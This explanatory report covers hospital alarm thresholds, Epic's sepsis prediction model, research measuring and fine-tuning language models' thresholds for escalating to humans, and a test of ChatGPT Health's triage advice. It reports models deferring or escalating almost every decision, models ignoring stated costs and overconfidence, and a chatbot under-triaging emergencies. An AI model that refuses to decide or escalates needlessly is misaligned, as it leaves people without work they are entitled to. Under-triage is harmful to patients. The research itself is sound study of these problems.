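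A short delay before an alarm sounds removes alarms for problems that quickly resolve themselves. In a Kenyan unit for newborns, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. At UCSF's cardiac unit, monitors raised 6,196 alarms about the ST segment, a part of the heart tracing that shifts when the heart muscle is short of blood. By definition, a shift is a sign of this only if it is at least 1 millimetre and lasts at least a minute, but 91% of the alarms were for shorter shifts. A one-minute delay would have removed those alarms without missing any episode that met the definition. However, the hospital's monitors were set to respond only to shifts of at least 2 millimetres, so they could still miss a smaller shift that persisted.

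The harm a delay can do depends on how fast the patient can deteriorate. Waiting 30 seconds before sounding an alarm would have silenced 156 of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia in the patients without the device-treated episodes. It would also have delayed the 12 life-threatening ones.

These are calculations from recorded alarms, and there is much less evidence on what hospitals miss after they change the settings. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* warns that hospitals have widened their limits, making monitors less sensitive, without follow-up data on safety. Such data are hard to collect because episodes that need treatment are rare. If a new setting hid one in ten of them, UCSF would have missed about one in the month of the study and could easily have attributed it to bad luck.

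Training can also help. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* tested a manual for intensive care nurses. A response counted as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted it, and either dealt with the cause or told a doctor. The share of effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, but nurses still silenced, ignored or answered late more than half of the alarms.

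### The Epic sepsis model in 2021

A monitor alarm usually reports a measurement that is already abnormal. Prediction software is designed to warn staff earlier by combining many measurements into one score. The best-known example is Epic Systems' model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic sells the electronic records system that many American hospitals use. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

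Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the first version of Epic's sepsis model by 2021, when researchers at Michigan Medicine published an independent test of it. According to the NHLBI, a US government health institute, they used records from 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives a precision of 12%, so staff would have to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Flagging patients at random would have had a precision of about 7%.

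Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that if staff re-examined a patient at every high score, they would need 109 evaluations to find each case of sepsis that developed within four hours. Few of the alerts would have given doctors new information, according to the article. Epic's model flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 stays it flagged.

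Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while doctors and nurses would need a higher one. This is sound in principle, because reviewing an alert disrupts a dedicated team's work less than a busy ward nurse's. Epic also pointed out that the 183 patients might otherwise have been missed. But a higher threshold could only have increased the share of cases the model missed, which was already 67%.

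Changing the alert threshold cannot fix a model that ranks patients badly. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, Epic's sepsis model gave the septic patient the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported. The model did worse than reported partly because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from when doctors intervened, and so had trained the model to predict cases that doctors already recognised.

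*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later test on 77,000 patients, which found that the model relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model's ranking score fell from 62% to 47% when the researchers used only predictions made before treatment began, so it was no better than chance when a warning would have been most useful.

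### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

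| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Ranking score | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |

The new version beat the old one in every system. At the same sensitivity, the original's precision was only 7% to 14%. The new version also depended less on doctors' suspicions, since its ranking score fell by only one to three percentage points when Wong and colleagues excluded scores that came after doctors had ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested it at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts and found a larger drop in one comparison, from 89% overall to 75% when they used only predictions made before doctors ordered a lactate test, which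 often indicates that they suspect sepsis.

Wong and colleagues excluded patients from the 60% figure if they met the definition of sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable until then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses would reduce the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. But many of those misses might do little harm. The definition required doctors to have ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so they probably already suspected an infection.

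Under that definition, patients whose sepsis was never treated counted as healthy, and correct alerts about them counted as false alarms. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that later made it count as correct. Dutta and colleagues prevented this by hiding the scores from staff. They also tried three definitions of sepsis, which gave the model a precision of 11.4%, 6.8% and 5.9%.

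### Moving the threshold

The table applies Dutta and colleagues' rates to the study's 198,494 hospital visits, 5,832 of which involved sepsis, to show what a hospital gains and loses by changing the threshold.

| | Score of 9 | Higher score, chosen to catch 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Visits flagged | 42,000 | 17,500 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 1,000 | 2,300 |
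| Precision | 11.4% | 20% |

At a threshold score of 9, staff evaluate about nine patients for each case they find. But lowering the threshold to 9 adds about 24,600 evaluations and finds only about 1,300 more cases, or one for every 19 additional evaluations. A hospital should therefore choose the lower threshold only if it is willing to do more than 19 evaluations to find one more case. If it is willing to do only 12, using the model at a score of 9 may still be better than not using it, but the higher threshold would be better than either.

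Hospitals can't simply copy each other's thresholds. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer. Even after retraining, the scores are not probabilities, and Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Wong and colleagues suggest that hospitals differ partly because sepsis that begins after admission is harder to predict than sepsis that patients arrive with, and because specialist hospitals treat more complicated patients.

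A threshold can also stop working in the hospital that chose it. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts from the original model jumped when the pandemic began, although the hospitals had fewer patients. A hospital that had set its threshold in 2019 to match alerts to staffing would have had to reset it a few months later.

Whether the alerts save lives is less certain. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of various alert systems and found that patients' risk of death was 19% lower with alerts. For Epic's model, Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting better outcomes, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the alerts began. But that study identified sepsis from billing codes, and the alerts may have led doctors to diagnose milder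 cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved no one.

### Silencing repeated alerts

Because the model updates its score every 15 minutes, one patient can trigger many alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the revised model, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. At a threshold of 25, there were 6 false alerts for every true one if each patient counted once. When the researchers checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the ratio was 24 to 1. The per-patient count describes how many people staff would need to assess, while the hourly count is closer to what a nurse sees on the screen.

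Many hospitals silence further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts but left precision low. Tuttle and colleagues found that an eight-hour silence lowered the model's hourly ranking score from 62% to 53%, barely better than chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early in their stay, and the silence then blocks the alerts that would come shortly before the sepsis begins. A hospital might avoid some of these misses by letting a sharp rise in the patient's risk score override the silence, though neither group tested that.

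## Experiments that measure and train models' escalation thresholds

Hospitals that use Epic's sepsis model choose the score that triggers an alert. A language model usually has no such setting, but it behaves as if it had a threshold when it decides whether to escalate to a human. Two models from the same company can have very different thresholds. Researchers can now measure these implicit thresholds, but changing them reliably is harder.

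### The escalation curve

To find the implicit thresholds of eight models, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told each one how accurate a prediction was likely to be. They used records of four kinds of human decisions: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person rated higher.

In each test, the model first read a case, such as a loan application, along with a note about a simple statistical predictor built from the same records. The note might give the share of applicants with a credit score above 700 who got their loan, such as 91%. The model predicted what the human had decided, then, in a second step, chose either to act on its prediction or to escalate the case to a human.

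Different notes gave different accuracies, so the researchers could plot an escalation curve for each model, showing how often it escalated at each accuracy. All eight models escalated less when accuracy was higher. To summarize each curve as one number, the researchers fitted a straight line to it and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%. This is the implicit threshold, the accuracy at which the model escalates half the time. A higher threshold means more escalation, although the paper's introduction words this the other way round.

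The number is only a rough summary, because several curves rose in places where they should have fallen and a straight line doesn't show this. The note also describes the predictor's accuracy, which equals the model's own chance of being right only if the model makes the same prediction.

### The thresholds of eight models

Under the cost rule, an agent should act only above a threshold of 1 − c/m. The last column gives the cost ratio at which each model's implicit threshold would be correct.

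| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

GPT-5-mini behaved as if a wrong action were about twice as bad as bothering a human, and GPT-5-nano as if it were 11 times as bad. For the last two models, the fitted escalation rate was still above 50% at perfect accuracy, which would not be justified however bad a wrong action was relative to bothering a human.

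Model size did not predict the escalation threshold. The larger Qwen model escalated more than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini escalated much less than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini to get better predictions would also get far fewer escalations, perhaps without noticing. Nobody had told the models what an error cost, so any match between their thresholds and a company's costs would be a coincidence.

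### How sure the models are without help

In practice, a model rarely gets a note about its accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju therefore repeated the test without one and used the escalation curve in reverse, inferring the model's confidence from its escalation rate. For example, if a model escalates 30% of loan applications without a note, and also 30% when a note gives its accuracy as 88%, they would infer that without the note it acts as if it were 88% sure.

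By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Their average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their real accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its real accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 percentage points too low on one type of loan application and 27 points too high on one type of Wikipedia comment.

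The inference works only if a model's threshold stays the same without the note, which may not be true. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models to diagnose patients or defer the decision. The models deferred less when the prompt included a probability of disease, even when it was their own earlier estimate. If the models in the escalation study reacted the same way, they would have escalated more without a note, and the method would have underestimated their confidence, so their overconfidence could be worse than it appears.

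### Telling a model the cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two of the models that acting on a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating. At that ratio, a model should escalate whenever its accuracy is below 75%. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched this rule, with and without the stated ratio, and with and without extra reasoning before the decision.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
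|---|---|---|
| No cost stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The first row shows only how far the models' default behaviour happened to agree with a ratio of 4. The models had no way of knowing the cost, so the row doesn't measure obedience.

For Qwen3.5-9B, neither the cost nor the reasoning helped much alone, but together they added 16.8 points. The researchers think the cost gives the model a reason to escalate and the reasoning lets it work out when. This explanation fits GPT-5-mini less well, because that model improved by 11.1 points with the cost alone, 8.5 with more reasoning alone, and 22.4 with both, which is not much more than the sum. OpenAI doesn't let users switch off GPT-5-mini's reasoning completely, so it may have been doing some of the calculation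 even without the extra reasoning. The tests with more reasoning also used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 in the others.

### Fine-tuning on the cost rule

Even the best of these results left GPT-5-mini wrong in about one case in eight. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which means that they trained it further on examples of the behaviour they wanted. Each example ended with a worked answer that followed the same steps:

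1. Read the accuracy in the note, for example 70%.
2. Subtract it from 100% to get the error rate, 30%.
3. Multiply the error rate by the cost ratio. If the ratio is 4, the expected cost of acting is 1.2.
4. Compare the result with 1, the cost of escalating. Since 1.2 is more than 1, escalate.

With an accuracy of 85%, the expected cost would be 0.6 and the model should act.

The training examples came from three datasets (hotel bookings, loans and Wikipedia comments), with six cost ratios from 2 to 50 and four ways of describing the costs. The researchers kept film ratings out of training to test whether the model had learned a general method. The model made the right decision in every film case. It also scored 100% on the other three datasets, except on hotel bookings when the prompt gave the costs in dollars, where it scored 98.3%.

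Without the note about accuracy, the model's score fell to about 84% on both hotels and loans. It still followed the steps but made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Even the 84% score overstates the model's ability. At a ratio of 50, a model should escalate unless it is more than 98% sure, so almost any invented figure leads to the right decision. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold of 75% is close to the invented figures, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

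The experiment shows that a small model can learn to find two numbers in a text and apply the cost rule to them. This is useful because the model often failed to do so without training. But the researchers supplied both numbers, and a few lines of ordinary software could have done the rest. Every error within a test also had the same cost, whether the bad loan it approved was large or small, so the model never had to judge which cases were significant.

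The perfect score on films also shows generalisation only to a new subject, since the costs were apparently described in familiar ways. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, varied both the subject and the way costs were described. They asked six small models to state a probability and then choose an action given the costs. Before training, a quarter to a half of the models' decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. After training on short answers, five of the six did almost as well on new subjects as on familiar ones. But when the costs came in an unfamiliar form, such as a bet or a trade, 16% to 43% of decisions were still inconsistent. Models that wrote out the calculation usually did better, but they also did worst on unfamiliar forms.

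### Do newer models follow stated costs?

Some newer models can be told how bad one error is relative to another and follow that ratio without special training. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 1,248 short medical cases. In one query, they asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. In another, they asked whether to send the patient to an emergency department, and stated how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary visit, with ratios from 1/100 to 100. They compared the two sets of answers to work out which ratio each model was actually applying.

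GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range, even with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek's V4 models did so only with reasoning switched on, and GPT-5-mini hardly reacted to the ratio with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. This supports the earlier finding that a model needs either enough ability or enough reasoning to use a stated cost. However, the test compares each model's decisions with its own probabilities, which were poorly calibrated for most models, so a model can apply a ratio of 10 faithfully and still send home patients whom a doctor using the same ratio would not.

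In other tests, models have almost completely ignored the penalty for asking for help. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions that they could answer themselves or pass to an expert. A right answer earned one point, whoever gave it, and asking the expert lost the model points. At the largest penalty, 1.5 points, a model that asked scored at most −0.5, while one that answered wrongly scored 0. Models therefore had no reason to ask, however unsure they were. All seven of the main models still asked in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases.

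Oddly, raising the penalty for waiting for the expert from zero to 0.1 points made four of the seven models ask 12 to 14 percentage points more often. Telling models that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points at stake, also made five of them ask more often. Perhaps any extra mention of the expert makes models more likely to ask, whatever its content. But raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95%, which should have increased the rate of asking by at least 42 percentage points, changed it by less than six in either direction.

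All seven models used their uncertainty, asking more often when they were less confident. When You and colleagues gave them two numbers, they picked the larger at least 98.5% of the time. But given the accuracies and the penalty for asking, they chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, where always choosing the same action would have scored 50%. This rose to between 83.4% and 99.7% when the prompt included the expected score of each action. The models seem to have trouble combining the numbers, which is the step Qwen3.5-9B learned from the worked answers.

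These seven models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers had turned off their reasoning. A broader test covered 46 models from nine developers, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. At the highest price, 28 of them clearly asked more than 5% of the time and 16 more than half of the time. Results varied greatly between models, which also had to give their answers in different ways, so the test is better evidence that the problem is common than of which models have it.

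When models can abstain instead of answering, they tend to make the opposite mistake and answer too often. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a test of 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. The prompt stated a penalty for wrong answers and told the models to maximise their expected score. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure at a penalty of 1, or more than 99% sure at a penalty of 100. The models almost never abstained at either penalty.

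*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering hard questions even when their stated confidence was too low to justify it. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. These results suggest that high confidence alone does not explain why models answer.

So models asked an expert too often in one experiment and abstained too rarely in two others, and in all three the price had little effect on their decisions. The way a prompt offers the option may matter more. Moon told small models to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly lowered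 the abstention rate, by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. A test of an escalation threshold therefore has to vary the threshold and check that the decisions change with it, because the jump from 20% to 91% could by itself be mistaken for suitable caution.

### When the model must estimate its own accuracy

Fine-tuning is less successful when the model has to supply the probability itself. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples with two thresholds, but the model did not consistently follow other thresholds. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, but its choices of which questions to answer often differed from the rule's.

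You et al. also fine-tuned three small models to make better use of the expert. The training cut the points they lost through bad choices by 59% to 87%, but it also made them less consistent between offers of equal value. For example, a model should treat an expert who is right 80% of the time for a 0.1-point deduction the same as one who is right 90% of the time for a 0.2-point deduction. The models gave different answers to a set of three equivalent offers 5% to 10% of the time before training and 11% to 31% of the time afterwards.

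The inconsistency may partly result from responding to the offers, because a model that always asks is perfectly consistent. The two most consistent models in the study were ones that You and colleagues had deliberately trained on flawed examples, and their decisions hardly ever switched at the right point.

A simpler solution is to take the decision away from the model. In a study by You and colleagues, eight models chose whether to answer trivia questions or ask a larger model. The researchers then replaced these choices with a software rule that compared the expected scores for answering and asking. With the same answers to choose from, the rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question. It worked just as well with each model's average accuracy as with the model's confidence in each answer, which suggests that most of the gain came from taking the price of asking into account. An average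 would be a poor guide in work where a few unusual cases cause most of the harm.

### What a bad probability costs

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out how much a model's errors about its own accuracy can cost. In this theory, called Bayesian self-escalation, a small model works on a task and keeps updating its estimate of the chance that it will succeed. It can hand the task to a stronger model at any point. Let q be the chance that the stronger model gets the task right. Once the small model has finished its answer, it should hand the task over if its own chance of being right is below

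**q − c/m.**

If the receiver is always right, q is 1 and the threshold becomes 1 − c/m, the rule that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used. If the receiver is right 90% of the time and the penalty for asking is 15% of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 75%. The threshold is higher earlier in the task, because handing over also saves the remaining work. This comparison leaves out the option of carrying on for a while and deciding later with more evidence. Shaikh also calculates the best policy with that option included.

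The main result is a limit on the damage from bad estimates. If the model uses the threshold above, then

**average extra cost ≤ m × average error in the estimated probability.**

A wrong estimate adds no cost if it is on the same side of the threshold as the true probability, because the decision stays the same. If they are on opposite sides, the true probability is at least as close to the threshold as it is to the estimate, because the threshold lies between them. Acting and escalating cost the same at the threshold, and each percentage point between the threshold and the true probability makes the wrong choice more expensive by 1% of m, the cost of an error. So if an error costs $1,000 and the estimates are wrong by five percentage points on average, the extra cost averages at most $50 per task.

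Shaikh concludes that developers should work on calibration before the decision rule. This conclusion depends on the threshold already being right, as one of Shaikh's examples shows. Suppose an error carries a loss of 1, the best threshold is 75%, and the model uses 50% instead. If its true chance of success is 49% and it estimates 51%, it keeps a task it should have handed over. The estimate is off by only two percentage points, but keeping the task adds 0.26 to the expected loss, 13 times what the simple bound would allow.

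The "error" in the bound is also a stricter measure than ordinary calibration. A model that succeeds at 60% of its tasks and gives every task a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates can't be used to choose which tasks to hand over. Shaikh recommends measuring the average squared gap between the estimate and the result (the Brier score), which penalises uninformative estimates as well as miscalibrated ones.

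The worst cases are when the model is confident and wrong. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks in a simulation look like successes, the share of tasks with a correct final answer fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The model also escalated in only 37% of tasks, down from 47%, because it had no sign that anything was wrong. A supervisor who watched only the number of escalations might have mistaken this for an improvement.

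Shaikh also tried the idea on 257 programming tasks with two real models, a small one that solved 62.3% of the tasks and a large one that solved 80.9%. Handing tasks to the large model partway through raised the success rate to about 75%, with 30% less generated text than waiting for the small model to finish. The saving in money could differ, because the comparison counts text from both models equally, but the large model has almost five times as many parameters and costs more to run. The experiment covered only one pair of models, and it used a fixed threshold, so it didn't test the policy of waiting for more evidence.

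Of the 97 tasks that the small model failed, the large one also failed 43. Escalating those would have achieved nothing, so the formula has to include q, the receiver's accuracy. When the receiver is a person, alert fatigue also lowers q, so in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) the best threshold changes with the reviewer's workload. If asking is 5% as bad as an error and a tired reviewer's accuracy drops from 95% to 80%, the threshold falls from 90% to 75%. A model with a fixed threshold would keep sending the reviewer cases that it should now decide itself.

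### When nobody states the cost

Most people who use a language model never tell it how much worse one kind of error is than another. The medical-case tests of GPT-5.4 and the Claude models therefore also measured their default behavior. All of the models sensibly treated a missed emergency as worse than an unnecessary visit, but how much worse varied widely between models and even between reasoning settings of the same model. In the diagnosis experiments, some models deferred almost every decision, as if asking a doctor had no downside.

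Measuring a model's priorities from its behaviour is more reliable than asking about them. In the diagnosis experiments, Yamin and colleagues asked four models how they weighed missed illnesses against false alarms. The stated priorities correctly predicted 24% to 58% of the models' decisions, while priorities inferred from their behaviour fitted 61% to 82%. The stated priorities usually put more weight on missed illnesses, relative to false alarms, than the models' choices implied.

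A cautious model could instead report that it lacks necessary information. In their training study, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs in half of the cases with irrelevant text of the same length. For example, a model had to decide whether to offer extra support to a student who might drop out. The prompt included the cost of failing to help, but the cost of unnecessary help was replaced with a statement that the support took about 45 minutes to arrange. When asked to answer directly, small models without fine-tuning correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Fine-tuning raised this to between 85% and 99.7%.

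The trained models were worse at making the decision when nothing was missing. Five of the six did best when the researchers split the work, with one model checking whether the costs were given and another deciding. Their combined accuracy was between 88% and 99%. This would suit an organisation willing to set its own costs. But ordinary tasks seldom come with stated costs, so an agent that stopped whenever one was missing would stop almost constantly. An agent doing such work has to infer from context that deleting a database matters more than renaming a file.

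Few experiments test that ability directly. *ContextAdapt* (2026) comes fairly close. It rated 12 models' responses as appropriate in 93.7% of high-stakes scenarios and 83.4% of low-stakes ones. But the scenarios concerned values such as honesty and confidentiality, and a model that handles a confidential document well may still fail to ask before deleting it.

The escalation curves could provide a better test. A model that is 80% sure in both cases should escalate a loan decision more readily than a film recommendation. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju collected the data for this comparison, but they calculated one threshold for each model across all subject areas.

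They also ran a fifth set of cases, in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups of people and the model predicts which group a human would save. The six models they tested on these dilemmas escalated between 68% and 98% of them, and information about accuracy made little difference. Qwen3.5-9B predicted the human choice correctly 61% of the time. With its usual threshold of 56%, it should have escalated slightly less than half of the dilemmas, but it escalated 68%. The researchers attribute the high rates to uncertainty, since such dilemmas have no agreed answer. The models may also have treated a choice about who dies as one that a human should make, no matter how predictable the human's answer is.

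## Chatbots that advise patients how urgently to seek care

In most of the experiments above, the tester told the model how likely an error was or how serious its consequences would be. Someone who asks a chatbot about a wheeze at midnight provides neither, so the chatbot has to judge from the description alone whether the person needs an emergency department or can go back to bed.

Doctors and nurses call this triage, which means sorting patients by how soon they need care. The best-known test of a health chatbot used four levels:

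- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Under-triage, the medical term for under-flagging, means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage, or over-flagging, means recommending care that is more urgent than necessary. An under-triaged emergency can be fatal, while over-triaging a sore throat usually just wastes an appointment. Patients also may not follow the advice. In one study covered by the systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, 53% of patients whom a tool had classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours.

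### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York began testing it. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February.

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs, making 60 vignettes. They gave ChatGPT Health each vignette under 16 conditions, which produced 960 answers. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone else commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of transport.

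Three physicians independently set the right level for each vignette, using medical guidelines, and agreed closely. They settled on a single level for 30 vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other 30. The headline figures come from the vignettes with a single right level.

| Right level | Answers | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (home) | 128 | – | 64.8% |
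| B (weeks) | 128 | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C (24–48 hours) | 160 | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D (emergency) | 64 | 51.6% | – |

All 33 answers that under-triaged an emergency recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Most answers that over-triaged a level A case recommended an appointment in the next few weeks, and none sent the patient to an emergency department.

### Why moving one threshold would not help

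ChatGPT Health treated some emergencies as less urgent than they were and some minor complaints as more urgent. A chatbot that is simply too cautious over-triages many patients but misses few emergencies. Shifting all of ChatGPT Health's advice towards urgency would have caught more emergencies, but it would also have sent even more people with minor complaints to a doctor. A four-level scale has three thresholds, and to correct both errors OpenAI would have to raise the lowest and lower the highest.

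Even that would not be enough, because ChatGPT Health put some patients in the wrong order of urgency. The supplementary tables to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* include a patient with sudden weakness on one side of the face from Bell's palsy, a nerve problem that the physicians placed at level C. ChatGPT Health sent this patient to the emergency department in 22 of 32 answers. It sent a patient with a worsening asthma attack, which the physicians considered an emergency, in only 4 of 32. Caution about facial weakness is understandable, since it can also be a sign of a stroke, but a threshold low enough to catch the asthma attack would probably send almost every patient with Bell's palsy to the emergency department too.

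### Two scenarios behind the 52%

The 64 emergency answers came from only two scenarios, the asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin). ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers (88%) and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32 (16%).

According to the study's *Peer Review File* (2026), a referee objected to the small number of emergencies. The researchers then tested four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health gave the right advice in all 128 answers. Pooling these four scenarios with the original two would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Both rates depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither applies to emergencies in general.

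Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the chatbot recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger comes from how a condition is developing. The results fit this explanation, but two scenarios are too few to establish it. The same referee pointed out that the 16 conditions barely changed most answers, so the study contains far fewer than 960 independent tests.

### Naming the danger and advising a wait

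The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with test results, the patient's blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised. One answer described this as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

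Similarly, the wrong answers about ketoacidosis identified the condition but described it as early or mild, and several called the patient's normal potassium and kidney results reassuring. Ketoacidosis is an emergency even when it is mild. These answers would have passed a test of diagnosis, because the error was in judging how urgently the patient needed care.

The chatbot's stated confidence was not a useful indicator of errors. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the researchers found no reliable link between confidence and accuracy among answers to the same vignette. A rule that sent only low-confidence answers to a nurse would have missed many of the errors.

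### Which details changed the advice

Test results had the largest effect. For patients who could safely stay at home, 95% of ChatGPT Health's answers recommended more urgent care than necessary when it had no test results, compared with 34% when it did. For example, it told a patient with a sore throat to see a doctor in 13 of 16 answers when given only the symptoms, but in none when the patient also reported a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count.

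Reassuring test results could also mislead the chatbot. It underestimated the urgency of ketoacidosis in 5 of 16 answers with test results and in none of the answers without them. But across both emergency scenarios, it underestimated urgency in 56% of answers with results and 47% without, a difference small enough to be chance.

Comments from other people, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, had no detectable effect in clear cases. In borderline cases, they raised the share of answers that moved to a different level of urgency from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of all 40 moves, 21 were towards less urgent care, a slim majority that the study's abstract emphasises. Of the 32 moves that occurred with a comment, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians accepted.

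The patient's race, sex and obstacles to care had no detectable effect either, but the study could have missed a meaningful one. Its data are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients. When the ketoacidosis vignette included test results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 4 of 8 answers and white patients in 1 of 8, but eight answers per group are too few to distinguish bias from chance.

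### Suicide-crisis alerts

ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a link to the American 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. One vignette described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the vignette contained only symptoms and history, but in none when the researchers added normal blood results, which give no information about the risk of suicide. The physicians found the advice to see someone within 24 to 48 hours acceptable in both versions.

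The researchers then added five more scenarios about suicidal thoughts. Across all seven, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 answers, or 18%. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Girish Nadkarni, calling the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk".

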